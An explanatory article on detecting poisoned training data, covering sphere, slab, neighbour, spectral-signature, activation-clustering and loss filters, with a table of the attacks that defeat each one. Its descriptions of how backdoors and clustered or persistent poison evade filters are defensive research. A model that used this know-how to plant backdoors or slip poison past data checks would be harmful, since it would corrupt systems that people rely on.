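# Anomaly detection against poisoned training data: when a trusted sample is needed and how a poisoned one reverses the detector

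## Poisoned training data and the idea of filtering it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A spam filter or an image classifier learns from examples, many of which come from outside the organisation that builds the model, so anyone who can add examples can influence what it learns. In some systems this takes only a user account, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A *poisoned point* is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. A *legitimate point* is one that no attacker has touched, however unusual it looks. One family of defences assumes that poisoned points will look unusual and removes the points that look unusual enough before training begins.

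The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. NIST also lists attacks outside the laboratory. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then took it down after users poisoned it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware program, which made the service misclassify that whole family. All three attacks relied on the model continuing to learn from new data after its release. Research now also covers attacks on deep networks and large language models, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised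 Learning* (2026).

### What attackers want and what they change

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the possible goals of poisoning with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In indiscriminate or availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the classifier useless by adding training points that shift its decision boundary, so that it misclassifies stop signs in general. In targeted poisoning, the attacker leaves the boundary almost unchanged but bends it around one particular stop sign, so that the classifier labels that sign as a speed limit and still handles the others correctly. In a *backdoor* attack, the classifier works normally except that it labels any stop sign carrying the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch in the image, as a speed limit.

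An attack's goal affects how easy it is to detect. NIST observes that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because they lower accuracy. Targeted attacks cause no such drop, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls them insidious, and a backdoor does not show up on any test input that lacks the trigger. A defender who waits for bad test results will therefore miss both targeted and backdoor attacks, which is a large part of the case for inspecting the data itself.

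Attackers also differ in what they can alter. A training example for a classifier has two parts, the features (the image, or the text of the email) and the label. The simplest attack flips only the labels, though NIST warns that an attacker may need to control a large share of the data to ruin a model this way. An attacker who can't control the labels can alter only the features. In malware classification, for example, anybody can submit a file to a collection platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process assigns the label. A *clean-label attack* alters the features and leaves the correct label in place. The changes to an image can be too small to see, so a person checking the data sees a stop sign labeled "stop sign" and accepts it.

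Other attackers change both the input and its label. BadNets, the first backdoor attack, from 2017, stamped a small patch on some training images and gave those images the label of the attacker's choice. *NT-ML* (2025) describes clean-label backdoors as stealthier but less often successful, and NIST adds that they typically need more poisoned examples.

A pure label flip leaves an example's features unchanged, so a filter that uses only features cannot detect it. The filter has to check whether the features are unusual *for that label*. Even this check may miss a clean-label attack, because the label is correct.

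### The filter in four steps

Filtering relies on poisoned points looking unusual. The usual argument that they will, given by both Koh and colleagues and the survey by Cinà and colleagues, is that a poisoned point closely resembling the legitimate data has roughly the same effect on the model as legitimate data would. To change the model, the attacker has to place points away from the legitimate data, and an anomaly detector measures that distance. This argument is an intuition, not a theorem, and Koh and colleagues go on to build attacks that get around it. But it explains why filtering became so common; *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls filtering a dominant strategy among defences that act before training.

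A *filter* (the literature also says sanitisation defence) works like this:

1. Choose a *reference*, the data from which the filter takes its picture of normal.
2. Give every training point an *anomaly score*, a number for how far the point departs from that picture. It might be the distance to the average example with the same label. For images the filter often works on a neural network's internal representation of the picture instead of the pixels.
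3. Set a threshold and discard the points that score above it.
4. Train the model on what remains.

In symbols, let $R$ be the reference and $\beta = B(R)$ the picture of normal that the filter fits to it (for instance, one average per class). Let $s_\beta(x,y)$ be the anomaly score of a point with features $x$ and label $y$, and $\tau_y$ the threshold for that label. The points that the filter would accept form the *feasible set*

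$$\mathcal{F} = \{(x,y) : s_\beta(x,y) < \tau_y\}.$$

If $\mathcal{D}$ is the full training set, poison included, the defender then picks the model parameters

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}\cap\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on one example. The formula comes from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Its use is that it makes the attacker's position plain. Points outside $\mathcal{F}$ have no effect on the trained model, and a poisoned point inside $\mathcal{F}$ counts exactly as much as a legitimate one. So the question of how much harm an attacker can do becomes the question of how much harm fits inside $\mathcal{F}$.

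Defenders often set the threshold so that the filter removes a fixed share of the data. Koh and colleagues give the example of discarding the most anomalous 5% of each class. This is convenient, but the filter removes that share even when none of the data is poisoned. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes 5%, even a perfect ranking discards 4 legitimate points for each poisoned one.

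The *contamination rate* is the number of poisoned points divided by the size of the whole dataset. *NT-ML* uses this definition, but Koh and colleagues and Steinhardt and colleagues divide by the number of clean points. Their "30% poison" therefore means 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, a contamination rate of 23%. The difference hardly matters for small amounts of poison, since their 3% is a contamination rate of 2.9%.

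### How a filter can be wrong

Two rates describe a filter's performance. The *detection rate* $d$ is the share of poisoned points that it flags, and the *false alarm rate* $f$ is the share of legitimate points that it flags. Radar engineers plotted one of these rates against the other during the Second World War, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied them to systems that detect computer break-ins. Lowering the threshold for flagging a point raises both rates, and both reach 100% if the filter flags everything.

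Take 10,000 training points at a contamination rate of 1%, so 100 are poisoned and 9,900 legitimate. A filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% does this:

| Working detector | Flagged and removed | Passed and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 495 | 9,405 |

Most people would call a detector with these rates good, and yet only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The legitimate points outnumber the poisoned ones 99 to 1, so a small fraction of them still swamps a large fraction of the poison. With contamination rate $c$, Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are correct:

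$$\frac{c\,d}{c\,d + (1-c)\,f}.$$

At a contamination rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Intrusions are even rarer in Axelsson's hypothetical example, where a computer installation writes a million log records a day and about 20 of them are traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

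How much this matters is less clear for filtering than for Axelsson, who worried about a security officer learning to ignore the alarm. A filter's false alarms only remove training examples, and many datasets can lose 5% of those without much harm. But the filter removes the most unusual legitimate points rather than a random 5%, and these may be the only examples of some rare but real kind of case. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly assume that outliers among the clean data have little effect on the model, and their guarantees depend on this.

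The 10 poisoned points that got through make up about 0.1% of the remaining data, a tenfold reduction. Whether that is good enough depends on the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues note that, without a filter, a single poisoned point can sometimes change a model arbitrarily.

A filter can fail far worse than this. A *blind detector* flags almost nothing, so poisoned and legitimate points both pass. With both rates at 1%, for illustration, the same dataset gives:

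| Blind detector | Flagged and removed | Passed and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1 | 99 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 |

The contamination rate after filtering is 99 in 9,900, exactly the 1% it was before. The defender has gained nothing except, perhaps, confidence.

An *inverted detector* has a false alarm rate higher than its detection rate, so it removes legitimate points more readily than poisoned ones. The numbers here are again only an illustration:

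| Inverted detector | Flagged and removed | Passed and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 2 | 98 |
| Legitimate | 583 | 9,317 |

The detection rate is 2% and the false alarm rate 5.9%. The data that remain are slightly more contaminated than the data that went in, 1.04% against 1%. This follows from the definition. Filtering multiplies the ratio of poisoned to legitimate points by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f},$$

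and that factor exceeds 1 exactly when $f$ is larger than $d$. The defender would have done better to leave the data alone. In this table the harm is mild. In the extreme case, which a poisoned reference can bring about, the filter throws out nearly all the legitimate data and keeps the poison.

The inverted detector removes 585 points, the same number as the working one, so a defender can't tell them apart by the number removed. With a quota, that number is fixed in advance. Reversing the decisions of a detector that does worse than chance would improve it, as Axelsson notes, but the defender would first have to know that the detector is inverted, and measuring $d$ requires some points already known to be poisoned.

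### An example in one dimension

To see the role of the reference in a toy case, suppose each training point is a single number. Legitimate points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned points follow one with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. The two groups form separate humps with very few points between them.

When the filter's reference contains only clean data, and enough of it to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately, the estimates are about 0 and 1. The anomaly score is a point's distance from the mean in standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the cut-offs are −3 and +3, and the feasible set is the interval between them.

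The false alarm rate is about 0.27%, the chance that a normal variable falls more than 3 standard deviations from its mean. The filter misses a poisoned point only if the point lands below +3, which is 3 standard deviations below its own mean. This happens about 0.13% of the time, so the detection rate is about 99.87%. In the dataset of 10,000 with 100 poisoned points, the filter would remove about 27 legitimate points on average and nearly always at least 99 of the poisoned ones. Roughly 80% of its flags would be correct, compared with 15% for the working detector above, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the lower false alarm rate.

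The filter used no information about the poison, so its cut-offs would have been the same if the attacker had chosen −6 or 40. Anomaly detection is attractive largely because the defender does not need to guess the attack. The example also makes detection easy, because the poison sits six standard deviations from the mean and the attacker makes no effort to hide it.

It also relies on the filter being given reference data that is certain to be clean. Steinhardt and colleagues analyse defenders who know the true averages of the legitimate data, which they call oracles, and concede that nobody can implement one. A few filters avoid the need for clean reference data by using a rule written in advance, such as a list of permitted words for a text classifier. The rest have to estimate what is normal from examples.

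Most of the sanitisation defences that Cinà and colleagues review need only the training set itself, and a few also need a separate set of clean data. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) likewise separates methods that look for outliers from methods that rely on small trusted datasets. *SAGE* (2026), which cleans poisoned data by similarity to verified examples, belongs to the second group. Using the training set as the reference requires no extra data, but the filter then judges the attacker's points against a reference that includes them. A *trusted seed*, a small reference sample that the defender believes to be clean, excludes those points as long as that belief is correct. The choice of score and threshold matters less than it first appears, because both depend on where the reference comes from.

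## Filters that learn what is normal from the contaminated data

In the one-dimensional example, with legitimate points centred on 0 and poisoned points on 6, a filter that has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the contaminated data catches a smaller share of the poison as contamination rises. The poisoned points raise both estimates, which moves the upper cut-off higher. At a contamination rate of 1%, the estimates are 0.06 and 1.16, the upper cut-off moves from 3 to about 3.55, and the filter still catches 99.3% of the poison. At 10%, the estimated standard deviation is 2.06, the upper cut-off is 6.78, and the detection rate drops to 22%. At 20%, the cut-off reaches 9.0, and the filter catches about one poisoned point in 740.

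As contamination rises, the ranking of points by distance from the estimated mean stays correct for longer than the threshold does. At contamination rate $c$ the estimated mean is $6c$, so legitimate points lie about $6c$ from it and poisoned points about $6(1-c)$. A filter that removes a fixed quota of the furthest points would still remove mostly poison at 20%. It fails when poison makes up half the data, and above that it removes legitimate points first. Filters that use the contaminated data as their reference all need legitimate points to be in the majority, though not always across the whole dataset. The majority may have to hold within one class, or among the few points nearest to a suspect one.

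### Voting across slices of time

An early version of the idea comes from network security. Anomaly sensors learn what ordinary traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. They learn from recorded traffic, which usually contains some attacks, and a sensor that has learned an attack as normal will miss it later. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, proposed to clean the recording with the sensor itself. They relied on the observation that any one attack tends to bunch in time. A worm outbreak, for example, fades as defenders patch and quarantine the infected machines. Their procedure has four steps:

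1. Cut the traffic into slices of a few hours and train a small separate model, a "micro-model", on each slice.
2. Test every packet against every micro-model. Let $L_{ji}$ be 1 if model $i$ labels packet $j$ abnormal, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the labels, giving each model a weight $w_i$ equal to the number of packets it was trained on:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_{ji}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

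4. Keep the packets that score no higher than a threshold $V$, and train the final sensor on them.

Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts. They trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours, three hours each, and used the models' votes to clean the next 100 hours. They tested on the last 100 hours, which contained between 70 and 99 attack packets per host. A sensor called Anagram, trained without cleaning, detected none of these packets because its training traffic already contained such attacks. Trained on the cleaned traffic, it detected all of them on all three hosts, with false alarms on 0.10% to 0.34% of the traffic. A second sensor, Payl, detected only 61% to 87% of the attack packets after cleaning. Payl looks for unusual distributions of bytes, so it tends to miss attacks that imitate a site's normal distribution, even when its training data is clean.

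These figures measure the finished sensor's performance, not the share of attack packets that the vote removed from the training data, so they are indirect evidence about the filter. They are also somewhat inflated because they come from the thresholds that gave the best detection. Calibration was a burden for operators at the time, and *Adaptive anomaly detection via self-calibration and dynamic updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) later studied the effects of automating it.

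The vote fails when too many micro-models have learned an attack as normal. If a share $q$ of them, by weight, have done so, the remaining $1-q$ label the attack abnormal. Its score is then $1-q$, and the filter removes it only if $1-q > V$. With $V = 0.35$, the filter removes an attack present in 10% of the slices, which scores 0.9, but keeps one present in 70%, which scores 0.3. Lowering $V$ helps against long attacks, but the filter then also discards any legitimate packet that a small minority of the models label abnormal.

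So the attacker needs persistence more than volume. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice, and into the traffic they were about to clean, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The false alarm rate hardly moved, so an operator who watched only that rate would have had no warning.

Their remedy was for sites to exchange models of the traffic they had judged abnormal, so that each could use the others' models to clean its own data. When one site was poisoned and the other two had filtered out the attack, the exchange raised average detection at the poisoned site from about 45–52% to 100%. A quick version of the exchange at least roughly doubled the false alarm rate, since traffic that is odd at one site may be ordinary at another. A slower version avoided this by checking the packets themselves. Both versions depend on the other sites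 being clean, which is already a step towards a trusted reference.

### Distance from the class average

For labeled data the simplest filter measures the distance from a point to the average of its class, the class *centroid*. Write $\mu_y$ for the average of all training points with label $y$, poison included. The *sphere* filter, which Koh and colleagues call the L2 defence, uses the score

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2 ,$$

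so the accepted points of each class lie inside a ball. It assumes that poisoned points lie unusually far from the centroid in total.

That assumption weakens as the number of features grows, because every feature adds harmless variation to the distance. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A legitimate point then typically lies about 31.6 from the centroid, give or take 0.7. If an attacker shifts a point by 6 standard deviations in one feature, its typical distance rises only to about 32.2. That is within the ordinary variation, so distance no longer reveals a shift that was easy to find in one dimension.

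The *slab* filter, which Steinhardt and colleagues studied alongside the sphere, ignores most of that variation. It measures distance only along the line between the two class centroids, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$:

$$s(x,y) = \left|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top (x-\mu_y)\right| .$$

The slab filter uses this line on the reasoning that it is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart. The slab score registers all of the attacker's shift of 6 if the shift lies along the line, and none of it if the shift is at right angles to the line. Defenders therefore often combine the two filters.

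A filter that uses contaminated centroids gets less reliable as the amount of poison grows. On a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues could certify a low error with up to 5 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. With 30 per 100, an attack that moved the centroids raised the test error to 40%, while a filter with the true centroids would have kept it below 7%. On IMDB film reviews, which have many irrelevant word features, an attack succeeded even against a filter with the true centroids. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) dismissed both filters as not viable because of the IMDB result. That seems too harsh in general, since they worked well on images, but defenders working with text should take it seriously.

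### Neighbours

A filter can also score each point using nearby points instead of class averages. Koh and colleagues tested a version that uses the distance to a point's fifth nearest neighbour. This relies on poisoned points being isolated, so six poisoned points placed close together can evade it, because each has the other five as near neighbours.

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distance. The defence is designed for clean-label attacks on a single target image. For example, to get a particular airplane photo classified as a frog, the attacker slightly alters a few frog photos. They still look like frogs, but the network's internal features for them now lie close to those of the airplane. After training on these photos, the network puts that whole region, including the airplane,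 on the frog side of its boundary.

The alteration that makes the attack work also exposes it. In feature space the poisoned frogs have airplanes for neighbours. The filter finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training point in the network's second-to-last layer and removes the point if its label differs from the most common label among them. If there are $m$ poisoned points near the target and $k$ is larger than $2m$, their label can't be in the majority, whatever $m$ is exactly. Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, against two attacks. Feature collision moves each poisoned image next to the target, and convex polytope surrounds the target with them. A version of the sphere filter in the same feature space served as a comparison:

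| Attack | Poison per attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed, all attacks | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 in about 50,000 (0.1%) | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | 50 in about 50,000 (0.1%) | Sphere | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | 5 in about 500 (1%) | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | 5 in about 500 (1%) | Sphere | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

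Peri and colleagues were surprised at how much better the sphere filter did against the convex polytope attack. Part of the reason may be its quota, since it discarded about nine times the share of clean data that Deep k-NN did in that test. The low contamination rate also matters for Deep k-NN. At a 0.6% loss on 50,000 images, it discards about 300 clean images to catch 50 poisoned ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. That loss is acceptable on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy did not fall.

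A larger caveat is that in both experiments, the network that supplied the features was trained only on clean images. The filter's vote needed no trusted sample, but the filter still depended on a trusted network. A defender whose only network was trained on the contaminated data may not get features this well separated.

The vote can also fail when the targeted class has too few examples to form a majority among a poisoned point's neighbours. When that class had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the others, the filter's success rate fell, and Peri and colleagues restored it by copying the smaller class's examples. They recommend setting $k$ between one and two times the class size, because a smaller neighbourhood may consist almost entirely of other poisoned points, while a much larger one includes other classes and makes the filter discard clean data. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020),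 which introduced a later clean-label attack, confirmed that the filter catches every poisoned point once $k$ is about twice the number of poisoned points. It also found that most poisoned points pass the filter when they outnumber the target's own class. In one of its tests, stopping the attack completely required $k$ above 150, and the filter then discarded more than 70 points, 45 of them clean.

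### The main direction of variance

A class that contains a backdoor is really two groups under one label. If the attacker has added airplanes with a small mark and labeled them "bird", the class holds many real birds and a few marked airplanes. The mark is the only thing in those airplane pictures that predicts the label, so a network that learns the backdoor has to give it a lot of weight. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this pushes the two groups apart in the network's features and leaves a trace they call a *spectral signature*. Their filter works as follows:

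1. Train a network on the contaminated data.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ of all examples with that label and subtract their average $\bar R$.
3. Find $v$, the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition (SVD), gives it.
4. Score each example by its squared position along that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
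5. Remove the highest scorers from every class and train a new network from scratch.

The filter assumes that the gap between the two groups dominates the natural variation within the class. Tran and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the contamination rate within the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average features of the legitimate and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The groups separate if

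$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The gap must be about $11\sigma$ at a contamination rate of 5% and about $24\sigma$ at 1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, by the paper's own account, but the division by $\varepsilon$ matters. A few poisoned points add little variance, so small attacks are harder to find than large ones. Small attacks can still be effective. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the filter to models of source code, every attack configuration reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

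Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabeled, marked images to one class of 5,000, so that poison made up 4.8% or 9.1% of that class. With 500 poisoned images, at most 7 survived the filter in any of the eight attacks in their main results. With 250, none survived in four of the attacks, and 7, 10, 24 and 57 survived in the other four. The attack that left 57 images was the one the network had learned least well, and it had worked on only 74% of marked test images before filtering. After retraining, its success rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The filter seems to do best against strong backdoors, which are also the ones a defender most needs to remove.

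The procedure also removes many clean images. The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the procedure removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is poisoned. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are legitimate. That is a false alarm rate of 7%, and it doubles to 14% with a limit of 500. Accuracy on ordinary test images still stayed between 92% and 93%.

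Tran and colleagues also checked whether natural subgroups would mislead the filter. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and poisoned it with marked automobiles. The filter removed all the poison. The method failed on raw pixels, so it depends on what the network has learned.

Natural variation can still hide the signature in harder cases. SPECTRE is meant to prevent this. It estimates the covariance of the legitimate features (how they vary together) with a method that a minority of bad points cannot distort much. It then rescales the features so that natural variation is about equal in every direction, which makes the variation caused by poison stand out. This depends on the robust estimate accurately describing the legitimate data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against its own attack, DOORPING, on a technique that compresses a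 large training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE detected the poison on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, but could not separate poisoned from legitimate samples on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image set. It did so poorly on these two sets despite the advantage of examining only the class that the attacker had targeted, which a real defender would not know. However, such synthetic data is unusual, so these failures are weaker evidence about ordinary training sets.

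### Two clusters per class

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also start from the observation that a poisoned class contains two groups. They present their filter as the first to find backdoor poison without any verified data. The filter trains a network on the contaminated set, takes the last hidden layer's activations for every example, compresses them to about ten dimensions, and splits each class into two clusters with *k-means*. If a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold the poison, and it is the smaller one as long as the attacker controls less than half of the class.

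On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of every class poisoned, the clusters matched the true split between clean and poisoned data for 99.97% of the images, compared with 58.6% when the raw pixels were clustered. There were no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn how a stop sign differs from a speed-limit sign, so it keeps poisoned stop signs apart, but training doesn't require it to separate the subgroups inside one class.

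K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned. In clean classes the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of the examples, so a filter that always discarded it would remove a large part of an unpoisoned dataset. Chen and colleagues therefore tried flagging a cluster only if its share of the examples was no larger than the share the defender thought could be poisoned. This leaves little room for error, because the smaller cluster held 29% of the examples in one traffic-sign class with 30% poison and 30% in two clean digit classes.

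A better check, which they recommend, is to remove a cluster, train a new network without it and classify the removed examples. The new network mostly gives legitimate examples the label they already had, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The ratio of examples classified as their own label to those assigned to the most common other class was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and never above 0.13 for poisoned ones. The check requires an extra training run for each suspect cluster. It works because the poisoned examples are mislabeled, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to clean-label poison. Peri and colleagues also note that convex polytope attacks often do not form a tidy cluster.

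The published successes of spectral signatures and activation clustering date from 2018 and come from small image and text classifiers. The methods are still in use. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a spectral score in federated learning, where many participants train one model without pooling their data.

### The direction of the score

Each of these filters has to treat either high or low scores as suspicious. The choice seems obvious when the score is distance from an average, but it isn't when the score is training loss, and the wrong choice inverts the detector even when nobody has poisoned a seed.

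The *loss filter* that Koh and colleagues describe trains a model on the whole contaminated set and then removes the points that this model fits worst:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big], \qquad s(x,y)=\ell(\beta;x,y).$$

Filtering out the examples with the highest loss suits flipped labels. A model that has learned mostly from correct labels will give a stop sign labeled "speed limit" a low probability of being a speed-limit sign, so that example's loss is high. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* describes Trim, a similar filter for models that predict a number instead of a class. Trim fits a model to a subset of the data, computes the error on every point, refits on the points with the smallest errors, and repeats until the selection settles. Both filters assume that the legitimate points mostly determine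 the fitted model and that the poisoned points fit it poorly.

Models often learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss of both kinds under nine attacks. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the backdoored examples during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and it fell faster for stronger attacks. This makes sense because many triggers look the same in every poisoned image, and one fixed patch is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog.

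Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 training points are backdoored, and that a filter discards the 500 points with the highest loss after five epochs. If the backdoored points all have low loss by then, every discarded point is legitimate. The detection rate is 0%, the false alarm rate is 5.05%, and the contamination rate rises from 1% to 1.05%. The rise is small, but the filter has also removed the hardest legitimate examples.

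Reversing the filter to discard the 500 points with the lowest loss would catch this backdoor. But if the 100 poisoned points had flipped labels instead, the reversed filter would keep them all and discard 500 easy legitimate points. A defender who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot safely discard only one end. Discarding both ends covers both attacks but removes about twice as much clean data.

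Even for backdoors, low loss is an unreliable sign of poisoning. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cautions that its loss curves are averages, so some backdoored examples still have high loss early in training, and that many clean examples also have low loss after about 20 epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, found an exception in BadNets, the original patch attack, whose poisoned examples did not have lower loss than clean ones. It suggests that the patch was so small that random cropping during training sometimes removed it. If so, a routine training setting can change whether poisoned examples have low or high loss.

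The same ambiguity affects methods that use SVD. Koh and colleagues tested a filter that computes the main directions of variation in the data and removes the points that these directions describe badly, on the assumption that legitimate data determine the directions. The spectral signatures method removes the points furthest along the top direction, on the assumption that poison determines it. A backdoor strong enough to dominate the variance could therefore pass the first filter.

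A smaller problem is the sign of the spectral score. Tran and colleagues square the projection, but *SCRUB-FL* does not, and it flags only values well above the mean. SVD determines a direction only up to its sign, so it may return either $v$ or $-v$. Unless the program fixes the sign by another rule, the poison may score far below the mean and go unflagged.

Each filter's assumption fails under some identifiable attack:

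| Filter | Score | Assumption | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote across time slices | Share of micro-models that label a packet abnormal | Any one attack appears in a minority of slices | One that persists through most slices |
| Sphere | Distance to the class centroid | Poison lies far from the centroid | A shift in a few of very many features, or enough poison to move the centroid |
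| Slab | Distance along the line between centroids | Poison shifts points along that line | A shift at right angles to the line |
| Neighbour distance | Distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour | Poisoned points are isolated | Several poisoned points close together |
| Deep k-NN | Disagreement with the neighbours' most common label | Legitimate points outnumber poison nearby | More poisoned points than members of the target's class |
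| Spectral signatures | Squared projection on the top direction of variance | Poison dominates the variance within its class | A backdoor that is rare or only weakly learned |
| SPECTRE | The same idea after robust rescaling | The robust estimate describes the legitimate data | DOORPING, on CIFAR-10 and STL10 |
| Activation clustering | Membership of the smaller of two clusters | Poison forms a separate cluster and is a minority of its class | Poison in more than half of a class, or clean-label poison that does not cluster |
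| High loss | Training loss, high end suspicious | The model fits legitimate points better | Backdoors that the model learns quickly |
| Low loss | Early training loss, low end suspicious | The model learns poison faster | Flipped labels, or BadNets with a very small patch |

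## How poisoned points shift or evade such filters

Each of these filters draws a boundary around the data it will accept. The *honest boundary* is the one it would draw from the clean data alone. Poisoned points can get through either because they sit inside the honest boundary or because they have moved the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, poison centred on 6 survived in large numbers only because it pushed the upper cut-off outwards. Poison placed at 2.5 would have survived at any contamination rate, even if the filter had used the true mean and standard deviation.

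### Masking and swamping

Statisticians studied the moving boundary long before anyone deliberately poisoned training data. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites a warning about it from 1974. *Masking* happens when outliers distort the fitted model of normal data so much that they no longer look unusual. *Swamping* happens when the same distortion makes good points look like outliers. Masking lowers a filter's detection rate and swamping raises its false alarm rate, so a filter with severe masking and swamping can become an inverted detector.

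*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a small example. Someone measures a length five times and gets 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, but writes down the fourth value as 63.1. The usual test subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and flags any score above 2.5. The misplaced decimal point raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so the wrong value scores only 1.79 and passes.

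A bigger mistake would not have helped. With five numbers, no score can exceed 1.79, because an outlier that moves further away stretches the standard deviation in proportion. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, give a formula for this ceiling in terms of the sample size and the number of outliers. If $k$ of $n$ points share one outlying value, the highest score they can reach is

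$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{n\,k}},$$

which for large $n$ is about $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ at contamination rate $c$. At 10% this equals 3. So with a threshold of 3, the filter can't flag poison that makes up 10% of the data and sits at a single value, however far away that value is.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found in simulations of several outlier tests that outliers mask each other best when they are close together. Attackers can use this because they choose where the poison goes. Swamping can be just as severe. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) simulated a method that scores each point by leaving it out of the data. Its false alarm rate was meant to be 5%, but it came close to 100% in an example built to produce strong swamping.

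NIST's *GRUBBS TEST*, a manual page for a standard outlier test, attributes both effects to the number of outliers the analyst tests for. A test for one outlier may find none when there are two, because each hides the other. Removing one outlier at a time and retesting does not solve this, since the procedure can stop at the first step. A test for two outliers may flag two points when there is only one outlier.

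Masking also affects models fitted to the data. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars against their temperature. Most stars follow an upward trend, but four giant stars tilt the fitted line so far that it slopes downward. The giants then lie no further from the line than some ordinary stars, so an analyst looking for large errors would miss them. The loss filter has the same weakness, because it scores each point with a model trained partly on the poison. The giants are also correct observations of an unusual kind of star, so a filter that found them would discard legitimate points.

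The standard remedy is to use estimates that a minority of points cannot move far. The *breakdown value* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, can move it arbitrarily far. It is practically 0% for the mean of a large sample and about 50% for the median. With the median and a matching measure of spread, the test on the five lengths gives the wrong value a score of 1,277.5. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows a robust regression avoiding both masking and swamping in the same way.

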